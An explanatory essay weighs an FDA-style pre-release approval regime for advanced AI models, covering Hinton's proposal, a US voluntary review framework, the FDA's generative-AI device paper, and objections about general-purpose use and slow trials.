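The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called for an FDA-style approval system for AI, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Such a system would make developers prove that their models are safe rather than make the public prove harm. That seems fair, because developers know the most about their models and profit from releasing them. Testing before release matters more when a release is hard to undo, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. One national test would also spare hospitals and courts from each having to examine a model, which they don't have the staff to do.

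The United States has considered a milder approach. In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government was close to finalizing a framework for voluntary review of advanced models before release. It was still unclear which models would count as advanced and whether companies could refuse in practice.

The main objection is that regulators approve a drug or device for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. A single trial could measure how often IDx-DR was right because it looks for one eye disease, but no single accuracy figure exists for a model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. A regulator could get around this by testing the general model only for severe dangers, such as helping someone build a weapon, and leaving each particular use to the authority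 for that field. That seems the most workable version of the idea, but testers would find only the dangers they thought to look for. Even 3,000 trials without a serious failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000 on similar tasks.

Device regulators already face a small version of this problem. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. Its discussion paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports that approach but asks the FDA to refine it. The FDA's paper also suggests that developers of the underlying models could voluntarily give the agency confidential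 information about their models. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule maker that tells the regulator its ingredients without telling the drug company. Voluntary disclosure is of little use, though, if the developer of a widely used model declines to take part.

The other common objection is that trials are too slow. The iDAScore trial took about four years from its first patients to its published results, and a developer would probably have replaced a general-purpose model in that time. A regulator could approve a range of updates in advance and require new tests for anything beyond it. This should work for a sepsis alert, whose task stays the same. It would be harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know beforehand which abilities an update will change.

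"FDA-style" approval could also mean much less than it suggests. New drugs normally have to pass clinical trials, but most AI devices took the easier route of showing that they were similar to an older product. If advanced AI followed the device route, each model could qualify by resembling the last one, and many small changes could add up to a very different product. Even the drug route would be inadequate if it tested the model alone. Virginia's checklist sorted many offenders correctly by risk, but public safety did not detectably improve once judges had it. A regulator would therefore need to test an AI system together with the people who will act on its advice.
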